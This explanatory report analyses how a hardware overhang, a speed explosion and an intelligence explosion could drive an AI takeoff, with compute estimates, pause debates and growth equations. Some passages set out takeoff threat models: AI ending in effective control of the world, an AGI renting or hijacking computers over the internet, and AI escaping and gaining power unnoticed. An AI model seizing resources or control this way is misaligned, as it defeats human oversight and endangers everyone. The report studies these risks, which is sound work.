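# Hardware overhang, speed explosion and intelligence explosion: how each could feed the others in an AI takeoff

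## What are the three enablers, and what would count as a takeoff?

A hardware overhang, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each make artificial intelligence (AI) far more powerful in a short time. A hardware overhang exists when the world has more computing hardware than AI software can yet use well, so an advance in software has a large effect at once. In a speed explosion, AI designs faster machines, runs faster on them, and so designs the next machines sooner. In an intelligence explosion, AI designs more capable AI, which is even better at designing AI.

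People who study the risks of advanced AI treat a hardware overhang, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as possible enablers of a takeoff, meaning events that could cause one. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more powerful than humanity. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which began as a 2013 technical report, discusses all three together and briefly adds that several could happen at once and feed into each other. If so, an event that would stop on its own might continue because another supplies what it lacks.

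### Compute and what AI developers do with it

Compute usually means computing power as a quantity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. A company can double its compute by doubling its number of chips, or by replacing them with chips that each do twice the work.

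AI developers use compute to train models, run them and conduct experiments. During training, a program processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. For the most advanced models, this can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Running the trained model is called inference. The model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs hardware. Experiments test whether new ideas for building AI work.

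These uses compete for the same chips, and a stock large enough for one may be too small for another. A company might have enough compute to run a huge number of AI researchers but not enough for the experiments they would need. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments could halt progress.

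Tadepalli also separates two ways AI can get better at research. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Running efficiency is a broader term for how much work of a given quality an AI system does per unit of compute, in research or elsewhere. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 copies of a model that writes good code but cannot plan a research project. An advance that doubles running efficiency would let the data centre do the coding work of 2,000 copies, but the model still could not plan a research project.

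The operator can use that gain to run 2,000 copies at the old speed or, if the hardware permits, 1,000 copies at twice the speed. The choice matters for work in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Serial speed is the rate at which one AI system completes such steps, and adding copies does not increase it.

### Hard, soft, individual and collective takeoffs

How fast a takeoff must be to count as "hard" is a matter of convention, and definitions vary widely. Sotala and Yampolskiy took the term from Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, who had meant a period of months or less. They extended it to "a few years or less" because even a few years might leave society too little time to react. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) gives minutes, hours or days, with no precise boundary. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways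 to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put less emphasis on duration and define a hard takeoff as one so rapid that people get no opportunity to intervene.

The longest of these limits suits the subject best. Chan and colleagues point out that new hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A limit of hours or days would therefore rule out most contributions from new machines by definition. A takeoff is hard, then, if it takes a few years or less, and soft if it is slow enough for people to respond. These categories can overlap, since a three-year takeoff that governments managed to handle would be both hard and soft. The idea that a few years is too short for people to respond is still a guess about institutions.

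Definitions of takeoff also differ on what changes. *Brief Notes* uses the word only for the rate at which the AI systems' own intelligence changes, regardless of what people notice in the world around them. A hard takeoff in Sotala and Yampolskiy's sense ends with AI in effective control of the world. Intelligence and power can grow at different rates, since an AI system could become much smarter in a month and then need years to acquire factories, money or allies. The definition of takeoff given above is based on power.

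A takeoff can change pace. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a case in which AI progress looks like a soft takeoff for about ten years, and people relax, until a hardware breakthrough turns it into a hard one. In this case, one enabler arrives late and changes the course of another process.

Takeoffs differ in speed and in how many AI systems share in them. In an individual takeoff, one AI system, or one project's AI, pulls ahead of the rest of the world. In a collective takeoff, many AI systems that trade and exchange ideas together outgrow humanity, though none of them dominates. Which of the two is more likely is still disputed.

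*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes between a "concentrated take-off", an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement, whereas older writing often merged the two dimensions by picturing one machine that rewrites itself overnight. A concentrated take-off leaves one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else has. An intelligence explosion is explosive growth in the most advanced AI capabilities through feedback loops, and it could involve many systems and companies. Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, means that a particular system repeatedly improves itself. Any of these can occur without the others. A feedback loop can also die out, so anyone who expects an explosion should explain why the loop would grow.

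### Where the three-part scheme comes from

The survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy is mainly a catalogue of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They cover the three enablers in little more than a page, in a passage on why AGI might become powerful quickly. They sort hard takeoffs by what improves or becomes available: the quantity of hardware, the quality of hardware, or the quality of software.

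A hardware overhang is a surplus of computing hardware that could build up if hardware progress outpaces software progress for a time. A comparison of supercomputers with the human brain illustrates this possibility. When someone then writes the missing software, there are already enough cheap machines to run thousands or millions of AGIs, and each later improvement can be copied to all of them.

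A speed explosion comes from improving the quality of hardware. An AGI that thinks at a human pace designs a second generation of hardware, which lets it think faster than a human. It then designs the third generation in less time, and the process continues until it reaches physical limits. According to the paper, better software could have the same effect, so the category is not strictly limited to hardware.

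The enabler that involves software quality is the intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In an intelligence explosion, each AGI is "qualitatively smarter" than its predecessor, whereas in a speed explosion it would only be faster.

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are both loops in which an AI system leads to an improved successor, and the time this takes is the generation time. A hardware overhang is a stock of spare computing capacity, which is gone once AI systems are using all of it, unless something creates more. An overhang can therefore boost a loop, but it can keep doing so only if the loop creates new spare capacity.

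Barrett and Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, built the scheme into a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also applied the same three headings to soft takeoffs, in which hardware or software improves gradually. They conceded in a footnote that one of the slow versions may be unlikely, because an AI that could obtain more hardware than its designers intended could probably obtain much of the world's hardware all at once.

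Sotala returned to the scheme in a 2016 blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, which argues that any one of several separate paths could lead to a bad outcome, so blocking one leaves the others open. The post responds to critics who had complained that arguments for AI risk need a long series of events to go one way, with the AI escaping and then gaining power without anyone noticing.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If three independent events each have a 20% chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 49%. The enablers are not independent, however. They all depend on AI of roughly human ability, so they would tend to arrive together or not at all, and one may set off another. The disjunctive argument also overlooks the possibility that each enabler would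 stall alone but two or three together would not.

The scheme reached its fullest form in Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a chapter that also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). The chapter boils the three down to more AI, faster AI and smarter AI. Sotala files all of them under individual takeoff. Beside it he lists other routes by which AI could become dangerously powerful:

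- a collective takeoff;
- a gradual shift of power as firms and governments hand work over to machines;
- mastery of a few crucial skills, such as cyberwarfare or the manipulation of people.

According to Sotala, spare hardware produces an individual takeoff only if a single AI fills it with its copies or subordinate agents. Otherwise, the takeoff is collective.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he started from the kinds of mind that could far surpass the human one. He distinguished three. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

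Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence are outcomes of a takeoff, and the enablers are ways of reaching them. Sotala pairs the speed explosion with speed superintelligence, the intelligence explosion with quality superintelligence and the hardware overhang with collective superintelligence. A note in the 2017 version of the survey keeps the first two pairings but says that an overhang may lead to any combination of the three kinds. That seems right, since someone with spare hardware can use it to run more copies, faster copies or larger models.

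### How widely authors now use "intelligence explosion"

Recent authors rarely follow the 2013 division. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The acceleration may come from software (better data, algorithms, code and research processes) or from better and more plentiful hardware. They single out the case in which software advances alone drive the acceleration.

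*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI improves chip design, and AI and robots build more chips. The software loop alone could drive a "software" intelligence explosion. Adding chip design gives an "AI-technology" explosion, and adding chip production as well gives a "full-stack" one.

The older scheme only partly matches these loops. AI-led chip design is closest to a speed explosion, but Forethought counts any gain in computing power, whether it makes AI systems faster or lets more of them run. AI-led chip production has no counterpart in the older scheme. It adds hardware, but chips that go straight into use do not form an overhang.

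Other work on the "intelligence explosion" is narrower than the name suggests. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) observes that many recent growth models measure how efficiently AI uses compute, because intelligence is so hard to measure. He argues that these models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", in which the same hardware does the work of ever more researchers who are not necessarily smarter than before. He regards the models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its intelligence.

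From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" narrowly, to mean a loop in which AI designs more capable AI. If better software alone drives the loop, on a fixed stock of hardware, it is a software intelligence explosion. Loops that depend on faster machines belong to the speed explosion. A model that tracks only efficiency describes a growing AI workforce, so it is relevant to an intelligence explosion only to the extent that a larger workforce produces more capable AI.

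### Six ways for one enabler to feed another

Each of the three enablers might contribute to the other two, which makes six possible links. The 2015 article explicitly names only one, from the overhang to the speed explosion. Sotala's blog post describes a chain in which an overhang contributes to a speed explosion, the speed explosion to an intelligence explosion, and the intelligence explosion back to the speed explosion. The later chapter includes all six links, but Sotala gives each about a sentence and does not estimate how strong any of them would be. The table states each link simply, as a possibility.

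| From | To | Possible link |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Speed explosion | Spare hardware lets more AI systems, or faster ones, work on the design of the next machines. |
| Hardware overhang | Intelligence explosion | Spare hardware lets a developer put many more AI researchers to work on better AI at once. |
| Speed explosion | Hardware overhang | Faster AI researchers take less time to find algorithms that need less hardware, which leaves some of the existing hardware spare. |
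| Speed explosion | Intelligence explosion | Faster AI researchers take less time to find the algorithms that make the next AI system more capable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Hardware overhang | Smarter AI finds algorithms that let the same hardware run more AI systems. |
| Intelligence explosion | Speed explosion | Smarter AI designs faster machines, or finds algorithms that run faster on the machines at hand. |

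## When does a hardware overhang arise, and what could it do by itself?

A hardware overhang arises when the software for general AI arrives later than the hardware that could run it. Suppose a computer powerful enough for one human-level AI costs $10 million, but nobody yet knows how to write the program. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the same $10 million will buy about 1,000 times as much computing 15 years later. Someone who writes the program at that point could immediately run about 1,000 copies on that budget.

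The hardware surplus grows the longer the software takes to develop. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought hardware might already have been ahead of software by 2012, when the best supercomputers rivalled some estimates of the brain's computing power but no program seemed to match the brain's general ability to learn.

### Brains and supercomputers

The two estimates they used date from the late 1990s and differ by a factor of 1,000. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement in about ten images a second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per point, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The whole brain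 is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, instead estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. About 100 signals a second cross each synapse, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher, but that it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same information.

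The table shows the speed of the fastest supercomputer divided by each estimate. The 1997 and 2005 speeds come from Bostrom, and the 2012 speed comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy.

| Date | Fastest supercomputer (operations per second) | Human brains it could match, at 10¹⁴ each (Moravec) | Human brains it could match, at 10¹⁷ each (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 0.015 | 0.000015 |
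| October 2005 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 | 0.0026 |
| November 2012 | about 10¹⁶ | about 100 | about 0.1 |

The fastest machine of 2012 could have run about 100 human-level AIs by Moravec's estimate, but not even one at full speed by Bostrom's. We therefore can't tell whether there was a hardware overhang in 2012 without knowing which estimate is closer. Both comparisons are also uncertain because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy warn, there is no reliable way to convert the operations in the brain estimates into the floating-point operations used to rank supercomputers.

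The comparison also assumes that the first AGI would use computing about as efficiently as a brain does. If it needed 1,000 times as much, hardware that could have run 1,000 brain-efficient copies would run only one.

The classic argument depends on hardware being cheap as well as powerful, because a machine powerful enough to imitate a human may be needed for other work. The supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were used for science. Moravec asked why anyone would tie one up to imitate a single human when millions of real ones were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

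Salamon (2011) stressed speed rather than the number of copies, arguing that if software is what holds AI back, then by the time someone writes it there may be enough hardware for AI to think far faster than humans.

### Why a late breakthrough would be sharper

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from a forecast that several AI researchers had made in one form or another. ("Singularity" is an older word for the upheaval that human-level AI might bring.) These researchers expected computing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within a few decades and the software to follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The doubtful step in this forecast is from cheap hardware to working software.

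Sandberg (2010) explains the doubt in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the talk he and Shulman gave. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, yet machine intelligence had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must run one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

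Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much hardware would be available when the first human-level AI appeared. If hardware is the obstacle, the first AI will run on about the largest machine its developers can afford, leaving little for more copies, and the supply of hardware will at first limit the speed of any intelligence explosion. If software is the obstacle, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough. The developers could then run many copies at once, or fast or large versions, and the explosion could be sudden.

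This implies that optimists about software should expect AI early, with a fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect it late, with a very abrupt one. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently predict a late but smooth takeoff.

The argument for a hardware overhang is sound if AI needs a fixed amount of hardware and a separate insight. It is weaker if developers can make up for mediocre software with more hardware. Someone will then reach human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run an inefficient version, before a large hardware surplus builds up.

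### The objection from deep learning

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, allows this kind of substitution. A model generally becomes more capable when trained with more compute, so a company with more chips can build a better model without waiting for a new idea. Companies therefore buy all the chips they can and use them.

*Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, shows that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Companies in this position are on the hardware-limited side of Shulman and Sandberg's division. The first AI able to do all of a researcher's work will probably come from a developer that has already stretched its budget,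 so it won't have a large stock of idle machines to run on.

But chips that are busy now can become free when a training run ends. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the developer can then use the same cluster to run many copies. Moravec described the same asymmetry in 1998. He imagined that big computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, would do the learning once. The manufacturer would then copy the result into huge numbers of robots with modest processors.

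An example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a cluster trains a model on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in 100 days. That is 200 billion tokens a day. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the model. The cluster could therefore generate up to 600 billion tokens a day. If an AI researcher uses 500,000 tokens in a day's work, the cluster could run 1.2 million such researchers.

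The model's size doesn't affect this estimate, because a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much compute both to train and to run. The real number would be lower, perhaps several times lower, because chips usually spend more of their time waiting for data when they generate text than when they train. Even so, the developer would go from having no such researchers to having hundreds of thousands.

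Deep learning prevents the kind of overhang in which hardware piles up unused for decades before the breakthrough. It still leaves another kind, because developing the breakthrough model requires much more hardware than running a single copy of it. The developer can use that hardware to run many copies as AI researchers, but can't train the next model on it at the same time.

### How many AI researchers could one developer run?

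Chan and colleagues estimate the number for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, using the compute it has for running models. They put this at enough to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. To find out how many tokens a day of research takes, they turn to a set of AI research tasks on which models worked for up to eight hours, a human working day. The models generated 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average. The division is then

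10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day. At 5 × 10⁶ tokens the workforce shrinks to 2 million, and at 5 × 10⁴ it grows to 200 million.

They adapted the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, which gave a median of 7 million workers and a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated the daily tokens in two ways. The first estimate, based on OpenAI's computing power for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, was between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, was around 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

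The harder part is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If a model needs the same number of tokens to do a day's work, OpenAI could have run the equivalent of 80 million workers. However, GPT-5, its main model at the time, typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the workforce falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens a day, which is between the estimate from thinking speed and those from software tasks.

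Epoch AI also tried the older method of dividing the available compute by the computing power of a brain. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for each brain, OpenAI's hardware could support only about 100,000 workers. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would raise that to about 1.2 million, and Bostrom's would lower it to about 1,200. The classic argument's "thousands or millions" of copies therefore fairly describes what one company could run in 2025, though its chips were already in use serving customers.

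These estimates count AI workers that do not exist yet. Epoch AI meant its figure to apply only to tasks that AI can already do. The estimate of 20 million researchers also assumes that OpenAI would stop serving its users and use all its inference compute for research. In 2025 that was about 44% of its total compute, so the company could still have used the rest for training and experiments.

Chan and colleagues' biggest assumption is that AI as good as an expert researcher will be about as cheap to run as today's models. It may well cost more, since more capable systems could be larger or think for longer. But the estimate leaves a lot of room for error. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at roughly 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers. For the number of AI researchers to fall from 20 million to 10,000, each would have to cost 2,000 times as much to run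 as Chan and colleagues assume, or 200 times as much if we start from their low figure of 2 million.

A disadvantage of that size might not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, the cost of an AI researcher that began 200 times too expensive would fall to today's costs in about two years, and sooner if AI found ways to cut its own running costs. An expensive first version would therefore delay the jump in the number of AI researchers and spread it out, but probably would not prevent it.

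### Why an overhang gives one jump

A developer with compute C can run C/k copies of an AI if each copy needs compute k. The number of useful copies is zero until the software exists, then rises to C/k as fast as the developer can start them. After that, it grows only if the developer gets more compute or each copy needs less. The overhang causes neither, so a developer that starts with 20 million AI researchers would still have 20 million a year later if nothing else changed.

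The copies keep working, so research could continue at a much higher rate than before. But the rate will keep rising only if people go on building chips, or if the copies set off a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion.

Whether the one jump could amount to a takeoff depends partly on the size of the software step. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast a long series of 1% software upgrades with a single upgrade from chimpanzee level to human level. After the single upgrade, AI could fill the available hardware with human-level workers all at once, whereas with small upgrades it takes over the hardware task by task and people see it happening.

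Recent progress is somewhere between the two. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (cited by Chan and colleagues). That is much slower than an overnight jump, but still a very large change in five months.

The size of the jump depends on how much each copy costs to run, as the calculations for OpenAI show. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that companies such as Amazon and Google rent out computing power by the hour, so an AGI could spend all its savings to briefly use far more than it could normally afford. They also raise the possibility that an AGI would hijack machines over the internet. The largest networks of hijacked computers in the studies they cite had at most 350,000 machines. If those were ordinary personal computers, they would add little to what a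 large AI developer already has.

The jump also takes time to have an effect. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected that AGIs would need training for some jobs, though fast computers could shorten it. Copying also helps. Bostrom noted in 1998 that once one AI has mastered a field, others can copy its program or internal settings and immediately perform at the same level. AI research is probably among the fields that AI workers would fill fastest, ahead of hospitals or steelworks, because the work is mostly digital and the developer needs nobody else's permission.

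Twenty million more workers would add only about 0.6% to the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion. Epoch AI judged that its 7 million would be too few to set off explosive economic growth even if they could fully replace human workers. Twenty million workers of human ability would fall well short of a takeoff unless they concentrated on something decisive. The obvious choice is AI research, where they would outnumber the human staff by about 2,000 to one. Research progress would not increase in proportion to the number of copies, however.

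### Would a pause in AI development build up an overhang?

A common argument against pausing AI development is that a pause could create an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on making AI more capable, during which chips continue to improve. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models with far more compute than anyone could use before it began. AI then quickly catches up with its old trend, and safety researchers and the public get little time with the models in between.

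In this scenario the surplus affects training first. Developers could skip several generations of models and train a much more capable one, then run many copies of it.

OpenAI used a version of the argument in 2023 to explain why building AGI soon might be safer than building it later. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shorter timelines seemed likely to lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", and also seemed easier to coordinate. A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by trial and error. By the same reasoning, a pause that delayed AGI while chips accumulated would make the eventual takeoff faster.

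The size of the surplus would depend on why compute grows. Suppose that chips double in performance for the same price every two years. Over a five-year pause, a fixed budget would come to buy nearly six times as much compute. If a developer's spending also grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, spending alone would multiply its compute by about 1,000. Most of such a company's compute growth therefore comes from higher spending, and investors would be very unlikely to keep quadrupling their spending on chips that nobody could use to train better models. A complete ban on that training would probably leave a surplus closer to sixfold than to 1,000-fold. The companies that warn about a surplus also pay for much of the hardware, so their warning is also an argument against their own purchases.

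AI Impacts searched the history of technology for similar cases, using a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all. It looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid catching up because an important input had improved during the pause.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. During the gap, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, record-breakers put them in cars, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. The record still did not quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed. Commenters on the same article on the forum LessWrong, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, also discussed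 the United States navy between the world wars as a candidate, but the size of a navy depends more on international politics than on technology.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, American scientists halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return when it ends. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs also improve more slowly. AI is one of the main markets for the chips it runs on, whereas fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

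The search is useful evidence that not every pause ends in a leap. But a reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The search also covered only pauses with outside causes, so it doesn't test the classic argument, in which progress waits for a difficult idea. AI Impacts did find a case of that kind in optical cables, where progress stalled because the next design needed three changes at once, then caught up with its old trend once engineers had made all three.

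A pause could also cover hardware. In 2010, Sandberg mentioned slowing chip progress as a way to prevent a large overhang, though he doubted that anyone would want to. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Such a limit could continue after the pause, so that developers put the surplus to use gradually.

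The riskiest kind of pause may be one that stops training but lets companies keep selling access to their existing models. Customers' payments would still fund more chips, and developers could switch much of the larger stock to training on the day the pause ended.

### How the 2026 proposals deal with an overhang

AI companies' proposals in late 2026 would slow AI down without stopping it. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety measures and people's capabilities grow.

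Unlike a ban with an end date, a limit on capability sets no date after which developers may use all their accumulated chips to build the most capable model they can. Chips may still pile up while developers wait at a threshold, but they would have to stop again at the next one. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a similar measure, a cap on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Both measures rely on enforcement, and the more hardware has accumulated, the further a developer that broke the rules could leap.

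On the same day, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a proposal for legal controls. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed testers would be able to block the training or release of a model, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

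Delays of 60 to 90 days would add little to an overhang. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 26% in 60 days and 41% in 90. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and compute growing at the same rate would increase about 17% in six weeks. The worry about a leap applies far more to a five-year ban than to a series of short delays.

None of these delays would reduce the number of copies a developer could run. OpenAI proposes to set its thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. A model's perplexity is the same whether a company runs one copy or 20 million. It also doesn't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. A developer waiting at a threshold could therefore do more AI research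 with its existing model, using its growing stock of chips to run more copies or let each copy reason for longer.

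## How would a speed explosion work, and what limits it?

A hardware overhang produces one jump, but a speed explosion could keep going because each round of work shortens the next. How far it goes depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than building.

### Why the waits add up to four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, put the idea in a few lines in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes. Suppose researchers who think at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers. If AI of human ability takes over the research, the first doubling also takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so it does the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

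2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so the total approaches four years but never passes it. After ten doublings the AI would run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the next doubling would take about 17 hours. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into the four years. This is called singular growth, meaning modeled growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

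Yudkowsky did not expect a real computer to do this. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he called the passage an illustration of feedback, "not a technical argument", and said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still thought the passage was too cautious overall, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence.

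The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling is 50% harder than the last, the waits are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and they add up to eight years. If each is twice as hard, the wait stays at two years.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* objects that packing ever more transistors into the same space, the trend known as Moore's law, becomes more expensive, more energy-intensive and physically harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is an increase of roughly 15% each time. At that rate the waits would add up to 4.7 years instead of four, so rising difficulty of the historical kind would barely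 slow the loop. A physical barrier that no amount of research can get round could stop it.

### The equations of Solomonoff and Moravec

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers. But the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) reaches infinity in a different way. Its AI scientists get cheaper rather than thinking faster, so a fixed budget buys more of them every year.

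Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. If developers spend a constant amount R each year on AI scientists, then

dc/dt = R x
d(ln x)/dt = A c.

The community grows by as many AI scientists as the budget buys, and computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halved the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the two equations gives

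dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, doubling the community quadruples the rate at which it grows, which is enough for singular growth. If R is 1, a year's budget at the starting prices buys AI scientists equal to the whole human community, and the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

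Solomonoff guessed that the hardware for one human-level machine cost $10 million in 1985 and that 10,000 such machines would match the computer science community. He projected that all 10,000 would cost $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent on machines from then on, his equations would make the community infinitely large after 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He also warned that costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

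Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If a constant number of humans add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and speed goes to infinity at a finite date. He then tested how much slower hardware progress could be and still give the same result.

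Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, since many inventions make older ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He was surprised to find that speed could still reach infinity if it grew with only the square of knowledge. When speed grew in proportion to knowledge, progress was only exponential.

Four years later, Moravec (2003) found the exact boundary in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, using a single quantity x that grows at the rate x^p. If p is even slightly above 1, x reaches infinity in finite time, but the date moves further away as p approaches 1. With p written as (n + 1)/n, the date is t = n.

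Growth that becomes infinite in finite time could take anywhere from a few years to centuries to do so, depending on p. If x starts out doubling every two years, one time unit in Moravec's model is 2.9 years. Growth then becomes infinite after 2.9 years if p is 2, 29 years if p is 1.1, and 290 years if p is 1.01. Only the first would count as a hard takeoff from the start.

In the equations, every improvement also helps with research immediately. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero, and a new generation of chips takes much longer to produce than a new idea.

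### Steps that AI cannot speed up

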